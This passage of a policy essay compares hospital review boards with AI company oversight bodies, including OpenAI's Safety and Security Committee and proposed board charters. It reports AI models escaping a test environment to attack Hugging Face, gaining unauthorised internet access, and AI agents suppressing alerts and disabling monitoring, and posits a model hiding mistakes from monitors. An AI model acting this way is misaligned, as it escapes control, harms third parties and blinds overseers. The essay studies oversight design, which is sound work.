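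The other loss is local knowledge. Participants at Green's workshop warned that a distant board might approve something that a state's law forbids. It might also treat a procedure as standard care everywhere when doctors in one region don't use it, and so underestimate the risk to patients there. The board is supposed to ask each site about such matters, but it may not ask the right questions, and the site may not think to volunteer the answers. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* finds that this is the most common worry about single IRBs, yet nobody has clearly specified what "local context" covers. The problem is probably narrower than people fear, since most of the differences between boards in the cystic fibrosis and Parkinson studies had no obvious local cause. A short list of questions about state law, usual treatment and the people likely to enrol would cover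 most of the examples from the workshop.

Local supervision is harder to replace. The single board can suspend a study, but only the investigator's own institution can discipline the investigator, and it may have to act on another board's findings without seeing all the evidence. Institutions also disagree about what counts as serious noncompliance. Affiliated boards in GAO's sample didn't make routine visits for other institutions, and two said they expected the local compliance office to report problems, so a study may go unmonitored if that office assumes the board is watching it.

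### What a fair test would measure

A study of either reform would have to measure how many serious flaws boards catch, how many sound studies they block and how long it takes before the first volunteer can enrol. Researchers could measure the first by sending boards protocols with a deliberate flaw, like the one GAO used in its undercover test, and the second by sending matching protocols without the flaw. If each board judged one flawed protocol, they would need about 200 boards in each group to reliably detect a fall in missed flaws from 20% to 10%. The country has roughly that many accredited organisations in total, so sending each board several protocols would be more practical.

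Random assignment would deal with the problem that better-funded programmes are more likely to seek accreditation. A funder could offer to pay the fees of small boards that want accreditation but can't afford it, and choose the winners by lottery. The boards that lost would be a fair comparison group. AAHRPP's *Application and Annual Fees* listed an application fee of $12,900 in 2024 for programmes with up to 100 protocols, so paying it for 100 boards would cost about $1.3 million.

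Testing the single IRB should be easier still. A trial comparing one board with many would give every study a review, so it would avoid the Common Rule's ban on testing review against no review. Privately funded drug trials may legally use either arrangement until FDA changes its rule, and federal agencies can exempt studies from the single-IRB requirement. If FDA adopts its proposal, it could phase the requirement in for randomly chosen groups of trials, which would allow a comparison until every trial has to use a single board.

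## What review boards at technology companies have been able to stop

A rule stops hospital officials from overruling an IRB, but no similar rule covers most of what technology companies build. A company usually creates its own review board, picks the members and decides what they may refuse, and it can later change any of this. No agency inspects these boards or sends them flawed proposals as a test. Most of the evidence about them comes from press reports, company announcements, people who resigned and one set of anonymous interviews.

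### Facebook, Google and Axon

Facebook's research review grew out of an experiment that no IRB had approved. For a week in January 2012, the company changed how many positive and negative posts appeared in the news feeds of about 689,000 people, to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. When the results came out in 2014, many users were angry that Facebook had experimented on their moods without asking. A Cornell University professor had co-written the paper, but Cornell's IRB had decided that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the professor had seen only the results.

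In October 2014 Facebook announced a review panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. It promised closer review of research on sensitive subjects, such as emotions, before the work began. This partly meets the first of the five conditions, that approval comes before the work. But the reviewers all worked for Facebook, and no outside rule prevented its executives from overruling them. Facebook didn't publish their decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel ever stopped a study.

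In March 2019 Google appointed an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which could give advice but had no veto. Some of the appointments met strong resistance, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). The council had no time to review anything, but its closure shows that a company can easily dismiss the outside advisers it appoints.

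The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted long enough to have a record. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of members voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about this plan, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public.

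Axon's review board could not veto face recognition or drones. Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition, which the company thought was not ready, and went against its advice on drones, which the chief executive wanted. The board members' resignations may have done more to stop the drones than their vote did, but members can resign only once. Axon later set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of products.

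Schuett and colleagues list several other company boards, but none of them clearly has the power to stop a launch. Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leaders. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but about content on Facebook and Instagram, not product releases. DeepMind's review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This suggests the committee had some influence over how DeepMind released the system, but it doesn't show that the committee could have refused the release.

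### Rules that a company makes for itself

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review powerful new models before their release. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft first denied the story, then acknowledged that it had run small tests before the board's review.

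Unlike Axon's board, this board was supposed to give approval first. But nobody told it about the tests, and the public record shows no penalty for bypassing it. A university that ran a drug trial without IRB approval would risk its federal funding, while Microsoft broke only an arrangement between two companies that both wanted the product to succeed.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

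A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, a less careful developer may produce much the same models. But a pledge to pause is supposed to withstand that competition. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that all the big developers say they want to do it right, but it is unclear whether the public can trust them to when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic's new policy allows it to continue in that situation. The company did not have to overrule anyone to change its policy, whereas a hospital president who dislikes an IRB's refusal cannot change the Common Rule.

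### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any of these boards. *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press interview carried by The Independent in late 2025, describes it as a four-person panel with authority to halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI set up the committee in 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left it later that year, which seemed to make it more independent.

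In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI reorganise to raise capital and make a profit more easily. The business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation still formally controls it. OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

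According to Kolter, the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had. They probably still made the committee harder to close, because OpenAI would have to explain the closure to two state attorneys general, whereas Google could close its council in a week and face only public criticism.

The agreements keep only the chair off the company's board. The committee's other three members at the time also sat on that board, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command. Directors have to think about revenue and competitors, so most of the people deciding whether to hold back a product also had reasons to want it launched. An IRB made up mostly of hospital employees has a similar problem, though it must include an outsider.

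In September 2026 the foundation added a critic, Paul Christiano, to its board and the committee, and he became a non-voting observer on the company's board (*Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI*, 2026). Christiano had helped develop a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback while he was at OpenAI, and later founded a non-profit that studies whether AI systems will do what people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published as he took the seat, he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

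A committee that includes Christiano is hard to call ignorant or complacent. With Kolter and Nakasone also on it, the committee seems to have more relevant expertise than most IRBs have when they review an unfamiliar drug. It is less clear that it has enough people to use that expertise. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. He added that the commitments could also "just be the words on paper".

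Published descriptions of the committee's power differ slightly. The Associated Press says the committee can halt releases. Kolter said it could, for example, "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report that draws on TechCrunch, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

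The power to approve and the power to halt differ most when the committee does nothing. A drug trial can't start until an IRB votes for it, so it won't start if the board never meets. If OpenAI's committee can only halt releases, a release goes ahead unless the members act, even if they overlooked a hazard or had no time to study it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, doesn't settle which power the committee has. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before outsiders get it. The review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording allows the committee to take part but doesn't commit OpenAI to waiting for its approval.

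The Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. The public record therefore contains no refusals, and the true number is unknown.

OpenAI's history also shows the risk of relying on formal powers. In 2023 its board, which then included Toner, used its clear legal authority to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The safety committee's members would remember this if they were considering blocking a launch that employees and investors badly wanted.

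### The 2026 pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of them had not been released to the public. A board that can only veto releases can't prevent harm that a model does during testing. To prevent an attack like this one, a board would need the power over training and testing that an IRB has over experiments.

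OpenAI held back its own work three times in the next few months. In August, Altman announced on social media that the company had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that the pause lasted two weeks for the latest models intended for release and longer for the largest planned run. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

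On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for now. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between a model that oversteps its instructions and one that gives up too easily, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised.

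None of these accounts mentions the Safety and Security Committee, but that is only weak evidence that it played no part, since its work is confidential and executives normally explain a company's decisions. The committee may have insisted on the delay, or Altman may have agreed to a recommendation from Jain's team before any committee member had to object. The episode shows that OpenAI can hold back a model when its safety staff and management both want to, but there is no public case of the committee opposing a launch that management wanted.

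The release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month comes closer to a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and began to release the model within days. If the committee had the final say, it either approved the release or let it go ahead. It may have demanded some of the safeguards first, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Cadena 3 reported the following week that Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's security incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his view.

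Toner thought delaying GPT-6.1 Astra was a good decision. She also said that there is no settled science of developing such systems safely, so the companies are improvising. OpenAI therefore sets "the bar" itself. An IRB also uses a good deal of judgement, but it applies criteria that someone else wrote and any applicant can read.

There was some movement towards earlier control in the autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It presents full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as a goal. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. A review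 board for AI would need the authority to give such an order and a similar control to carry it out, because a refusal is of little use if the model keeps running while staff work out how to stop it.

### The disputed report about the preparedness team

The committee's members have other jobs and depend on OpenAI's staff to test models and describe the risks, so a dispute over one of the company's teams matters to the committee too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) added that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that no single team now had a complete overview.

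OpenAI denied the Financial Times story the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reporting to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw the story. In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

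Specialists may well judge their own subjects better this way, but their reporting line matters more for the committee. According to OpenAI, they all report to the executive who explains the company's release decisions. If the committee also gets most of its evidence through that executive, it depends on management's version of the risks much as an IRB depends on the investigator's protocol. Without researchers of its own, the committee could miss something as important as the reports of lung damage that the Johns Hopkins board never found.

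### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, which made it a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It said it had investigated openly and would keep working with Bonta's office.

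Bonta is also one of the two officials who made the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, so someone outside the company is now willing to go to court to enforce its safety promises. He alleges in his suit that those promises are deceptive. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That would be a much heavier penalty than any Microsoft or Axon faced for going around a board.

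But it is a slow and uncertain way to back up a board's refusal. The reported claims are about unsafe testing and misleading the public, and they might not apply if OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection and nothing went wrong. Bonta also has to persuade a judge, four months after the attack, whereas OHRP stopped federally funded research at Johns Hopkins with a letter.

Detection may be the harder problem. By Bonta's account, OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. IRBs don't face this risk in a drug trial, because although researchers sometimes fail to report a change to the study, the drug itself doesn't interfere with the records. If OpenAI's own staff can't see what a model is doing, they can't report it to the committee.

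### Secret refusals and public quarrels

These cases are a poor sample of what company boards do. Reporters notice when nine members resign together, but if a board quietly persuades a company to drop a product, neither has much reason to announce it.

Suppose a board stops nine bad launches in private, and the company ignores it once, causing a public dispute. If outsiders hear about the dispute but only one in ten of the private refusals, they will know of about one success and one failure. They would think the board prevailed half the time, when it prevailed nine times out of ten.

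Secrecy hides failures too. The public heard about the tests in India more than a year later, and only because a former employee talked. Members of an internal panel like Facebook's would risk their jobs if they resigned from it as publicly as Axon's advisers did. Companies may also advertise their restraint, as OpenAI did when it named the model it was holding back. The public record could therefore make company boards look either weaker or stronger than they are. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet verify his own committee's decisions. The committee could publish the number of releases it delayed each year without revealing anything about the products.

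### Eight boards in an interview study

Anonymous interviews avoid some of this problem, because people can describe a board that never made the news. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on interviews by researchers at the non-profit institute RTI International. They contacted 35 people who work with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight of the 17 said their organisation had a board that reviewed algorithms.

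| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, more closely where risk is higher | Consensus |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Projects whose developers ask for review | No power to decide |
| Government | Depends on the level of risk | No power to decide |
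| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |

Five of the eight boards could block an algorithm, and all five were in finance or health. The only technology company with a board had not given it that power, and the other four technology interviewees reported no board at all. The pattern is suggestive, but there are very few boards. If five of the eight had received the power at random, all five would have been in finance or health about one time in nine.

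Boards with real power did not necessarily cause long delays. One person in finance said approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model and took two weeks to a month for a complex one. In one health organisation, however, the full process could take more than a year for tools used with electronic health records.

No interviewee thought an IRB was enough to review AI. They pointed out that IRBs cover only research, that data projects are often exempt, and that IRBs are not designed to monitor a product for years after its release. Thirteen of the 17 mentioned tension between responsible practice and profit. Several said enforcement was hard, especially where the board could not block a project. Two people from finance and health said their organisations would not compromise on review even when it was expensive, because patients, customers and reputation mattered more.

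Almost nobody could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and one counted problems caught before deployment. One bank or finance company judged its board by the absence of public failures, which could also be due to luck. Interviewees said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because nobody sees the accidents they prevent.

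Hadley and colleagues chose their participants to cover different sectors and do not claim that the results generalize. They also interviewed technical staff, who might know that a board had rejected a model but not that an executive later reversed the decision. The study shows which boards had formal authority to say no, but not how often they used it.

The most common explanation for success, given by ten of the 17, was that review fitted into controls the organisation already had. Banks were managing the risks of their financial models long before they used modern AI, and their regulators expect this. A bank that ignored its review board might have to explain why to a government examiner, which is probably one reason the board can refuse.

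## Proposals for a board inside the developer

A company that wants its own review board to be able to refuse work has to decide, before the first dispute, such things as who sits on the board, how it votes and what happens if management disagrees. In a paper written for companies facing these decisions, Schuett and colleagues sort the choices into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They don't recommend a single design, because they think most of the choices depend on the company.

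They suggest that a board could advise the directors on research priorities or mergers, oversee releases, help assess risks, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers. Of these, only overseeing releases is much like an IRB's work. They see the board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates others' work, and they warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes.

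Legal structure is the hardest choice for a board inside the company. The board's members are employees, and senior management or the directors can disband it. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding.

### Vetoes and votes

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics review of AI fails because nobody has the authority to say no. They are mainly concerned with academic research that ends up in weapons or surveillance. They would let a committee veto the transfer or deployment of a technology, but not research or publication. This limit protects academic freedom, but the veto would not obviously cover a training run, so an AI developer that borrowed the idea would have to extend it to cover training.

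IRBs are one of their models, though they acknowledge that IRBs consider only risks to participants, vary in quality and can come under the influence of their institutions. A developer could write a charter that doesn't restrict what its board considers, but the board could still be weak or captured.

Sahoo and colleagues are more confident about the benefits of IRBs than the evidence allows. They credit the boards with the decline in abusive research since Tuskegee, but laws and professional attitudes changed over the same period, and nobody has isolated the boards' effect. Their mathematical model doesn't show whether a veto works either. In the model, responsibility weakens as more organisations handle a technology. With six organisations, each with a 95% chance of coordinating, only about 13% of the responsibility is enforceable (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). A veto raises this to 100%, but only because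 the model assumes everyone obeys it.

Their sample charter for a university is more useful. The committee has eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can propose a veto. The committee then has 30 days to decide, and a veto needs five of the eight votes. The committee publishes its decisions and reconsiders every veto once a year, and researchers can appeal.

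This reverses the default at an IRB, where a study can't start until a majority votes for it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single national project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. She would make approval harder than at an IRB by requiring a supermajority of the project's board for the riskiest steps. The table compares the three rules for a board of eight, taking a supermajority to mean two-thirds.

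| Rule | Votes needed | Members needed to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Work goes ahead unless a majority vetoes it | 5 against | 5 |
| Work needs a majority in favour | 5 in favour | 4 |
| Work needs two-thirds in favour | 6 in favour | 3 |

The rules differ most when members are unsure. Suppose three of the eight can't decide and abstain. Under the veto rule, all five remaining members would have to oppose the work to stop it. If the work needed a majority of the full board, one opponent would be enough to stop it, and under the two-thirds rule it would stop even if nobody opposed it. Members will often be unsure about a new AI model, so whether work goes ahead by default could matter more than the number of sceptics on the board.

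A supermajority rule lets a few members block work that most of their colleagues consider safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require a supermajority only for decisions that may be hard to reverse, such as using a new model inside the project. A simple majority would be enough for matters like approving a new test.

### Members, money and information

A developer's charter should limit management's control over appointments, because Coast's chief executive got an advertisement approved by choosing who reviewed it. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members after the first group is appointed. They would also bar the company from removing members for their decisions.

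Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding for the same reason. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which has a budget of about $20 million a year, through a trust that it funds several years ahead. Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board had two official meetings a year. A board that meets twice a year could easily miss a whole training run. Schuett and colleagues add that a board can't respond to an emergency if it may meet only when the company asks it to.

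Even a well-paid board depends on others to tell it what is happening. A company can delay bad news or bury it in a long document, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources, including trusted employees and internal auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. She would also set up a team that only estimates risk, separate from the people who manage it. Such a team could make OpenAI's safety committee less dependent on management's account of the risks.

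Finding qualified members may be harder than paying them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, so a distinguished record in machine learning is not enough. Sahoo and colleagues want the people whom a technology could harm to have equal votes, partly because those people know how organisations use it in practice. But outside members of IRBs have mostly commented on consent forms, so outsiders on an AI board would probably need their own technical staff to help them question a training plan.

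### Stanford's experiment with grant money

The proposal with the best trial data comes from Stanford University, whose Ethics and Society Review deals with harms to society that an IRB may not consider. A one-year pilot began in spring 2020, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how they designed and ran the review.

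Researchers applying for a grant wrote a statement of at least a page about their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to other countries. They also had to explain how the project's design would reduce those risks. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two members of a faculty panel read each one and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discussed the most worrying proposals and asked some applicants to respond. The institute withheld the money until the review was complete.

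The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

Some applicants made real commitments. After the panel asked whether schools might use an AI tutor to replace teachers, the team building it agreed to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to detect stress at work. The panel asked how it would prevent misuse, for example by oppressive employers, but the team answered mainly with plans to protect its data. The panel settled for a promise to explain the system's privacy features in every paper. Other developers might follow that example, but these explanations wouldn't stop an employer from spying on its staff.

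Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied.

| Researchers' view | Share |
|---|---|
| The review had influenced the project's design | 58% |
| The same, among those the panel had asked to respond | 67% |
| The review made public criticism of the project less likely | 73% |
| Willing to go through the review again | 100% |

The last figure makes the process look slightly better than it was, since 37% of the researchers whom the panel had not asked to respond would go through it again only if they had to.

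In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a specific change they had made, and one had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Another said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. A medical researcher complained that the review raised problems but didn't help weigh them against the benefits, which IRBs often neglect to do too. The panel raised a new risk for 26 of the 35 small projects but suggested ways to reduce risks for only six.

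These results are encouraging but not strong evidence. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, with no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand. Some interviewees had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The evaluation also didn't test a refusal. The institute kept the final decision, so the panel could only recommend against a grant, and it never did.

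The review continued after the pilot. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring it for the institute's grants, and Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. Researchers evidently tolerate the review, but the 2021 study still seems to be the main evidence of its effects.

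Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a similar review for other resources, such as permission to hire. For an AI developer, the obvious choice is computing time. If the system that assigns chips required the board's approval before starting a large run, a team that skipped the review would have no chips to train on. This would help with the first condition, that approval comes before the work, and the fourth, that someone notices a bypass.

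### Points at which a board could act

A review can come too late to change much. Prunkl and colleagues point out that IRBs and funders review projects early, while conferences review finished research. In 2020, NeurIPS sent 13 papers to its ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise them, but the researchers had already done the work. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an AI model, too, can do harm before its release.

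The table lists the points at which a developer's board could intervene. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would vote at four of them: before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal use and before new permissions. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

| Point | What the board would decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
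| Before a large training run | Whether to start, and with what monitoring | The model doesn't exist yet, so members must judge from earlier ones |
| After pre-training | Whether to train the model further | The company has already spent a great deal |
| During reinforcement learning | Whether to continue after a warning sign | The model may change faster than the board can meet |
| Before internal use | Which tasks employees may give the model | The model may behave better in tests than at work |
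| Before new permissions | Whether the model gets, say, internet access | Many small requests can add up to a large one |
| Before release | Whether customers get the model | Customers and competitors are waiting |

A board that votes only once will act either with too little information or too late. A vote before training prevents the most harm if the board is right, but members know least at that point. By release they know much more, but the model may already have escaped during testing or been in use inside the company for months.

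Scheduled votes also can't deal with an emergency in the middle of a run. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop training by contacting a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the stop might have to justify it in writing within an hour. If a credible concern was still unresolved a few hours later, it would go to the board, which would decide whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could stop training to sabotage the project, but thinks that requiring senior approval for longer stops would limit the damage.

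At the scheduled votes, the technical team would have to present a safety case for the next step. US nuclear regulators similarly expect reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for AI models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that her project would probably have to pause at some point.

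OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues. This would be an improvement because it would bring review forward from release to training. But the requirement can stop a run only if someone outside the team that wants the run can reject the documentation. A board could have that job, provided that it treats a weak or missing safety case as a reason to stop.

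### A training run the chief executive wants

Suppose an AI developer has reserved computing capacity for a three-month training run that starts on 1 March. Its safety team has found that the previous model sometimes hid its mistakes from the monitoring system. In February the company's seven-member review board votes five to two that the run should not start until the team can reliably detect this behaviour. The chief executive expects a rival to release a better model by the summer and wants to start on time. The table applies the five conditions to three possible charters.

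| Condition | Advisory charter | Binding charter that the company can amend | Charter that an outsider can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval comes first | No | Yes, until the directors change the charter | Yes |
| No one inside can overrule a refusal | No, the chief executive decides | The chief executive can't, but the directors can | Yes, if changes need the outsider's consent |
| The board has information and skill | Depends on staff and access | Depends on staff and access | The outsider could insist on both |
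| Someone detects a bypass | There is no rule to bypass | Depends on employees and computing records | Yes, if the outsider receives those records |
| Someone outside punishes a bypass | No | No | Yes, if the penalty is quick or large enough |

Under the advisory charter, the chief executive can start the run on 1 March despite the board's objections without breaking any rule. The members can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave. Schuett and colleagues count these as ways to influence a company, and the resignations at Axon may have worked. But the public could easily picture armed drones in schools, and would be harder to anger about a training run that few people outside the company have heard of.

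Under the binding charter, the run does not start on 1 March. The chief executive can come back with a better way to monitor the model, which is what the board wanted. Otherwise, the chief executive can try to persuade the directors to rewrite the charter, replace some of the board's members, or raise the size at which a run needs approval. The chief executive might also describe the run as a continuation of an earlier one that the board approved. None of these steps would formally overrule the board. Anthropic was likewise able to change its pledge to pause rather than break it.

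The refusal still has some value, since the directors have to take responsibility for the run and any who share the review board's doubts can say so. Schuett and colleagues describe a clause, for contracts with an outside board, that would give those doubters more power. It would let the directors overrule the review board only with at least as large a majority as the board had. A company could put the same clause in an internal charter. After a vote of five to two, seven of nine directors would have to support the run, so three could keep the refusal in force. However, directors can usually repeal their own internal rules, so the clause would constrain them only as long as they chose to keep it.

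For the third charter, suppose the company has agreed with a state attorney general that large runs need the board's approval and that the charter can't change without the state's consent. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware are a looser version of this. The directors can no longer help the chief executive get around a refusal, so the chief executive must either accept it or break the agreement.

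Whether a company gains by breaking the agreement depends partly on how fast the state can act. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. At that pace, the company would finish the three-month run and have its model before the case began. The state would need the power to order an immediate stop, as OHRP did at Johns Hopkins, or to impose a penalty large enough that the company would expect to lose money on the run. If starting on time is worth $500 million to the company and it has a 50% chance of being punished, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Automatically notifying the state of every refusal and every large run would raise the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

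A hospital's IRB is much like the board with the third charter, because the hospital can't change the rule that protects the IRB's refusals. An internal board can therefore have gating authority, but only if that authority comes from outside the company.

If the safety team had not told the board that the previous model hid its mistakes, the members would probably have approved the run. The chief executive would then have had no refusal to overrule, and no charter would have helped.

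### The case for keeping the board inside

Supporters of internal boards can point to access, speed and expertise. Employees know whom to ask and understand how the company works, as Schuett and colleagues note, and the company has less reason to keep secrets from them. An internal board can meet the same afternoon if a model starts behaving strangely. Many of the people who understand the newest models best already work for the companies that build them.

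University and hospital boards provide some evidence for the first advantage. In GAO's sample, these affiliated boards were more likely than independent ones to make routine visits to studies. But good access doesn't guarantee a careful review, as the hexamethonium study at Johns Hopkins showed.

The record on speed is worse, since affiliated boards in the same sample took far longer than independent ones. Staffing probably explains more of that gap than affiliation does. A developer could get quick decisions by hiring full-time members for its own board, but it could also pay an outside board to decide quickly.

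Insiders' expertise is the strongest argument for a board inside the developer, but insiders also have divided loyalties. Members of academic IRBs have been reluctant to confront colleagues and have felt pressure from their institutions to approve protocols, though fewer reported such pressure in 2014 than in 2005.

Employees on an AI developer's review board may have more to lose by refusing a project than a professor on a hospital's board does. Refusing one trial hardly changes the professor's salary, but an engineer with shares in the developer could lose a good deal of money by delaying its next model. Some independent IRBs forbid their members to own shares in the company that runs the board. A developer could copy that rule and pay its board members a fixed salary, but the members might still expect to return to working for the executives whose project they had refused.

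## Proposals for a board outside the developer

Members of an outside board would not work for the executives whose projects they refused. But the developer might still choose the board, pay it and decide what it sees, much as a drug company does with a commercial IRB. The board might also have no power to refuse anything.

American lawmakers, companies and advocacy groups have proposed several kinds of outside review for AI. Depending on the proposal, a reviewer may observe the work, publish findings about it, certify that its safeguards are adequate, or block it from starting or continuing. Under most of the proposals, only the government could block work.

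### Observers, auditors and certifiers

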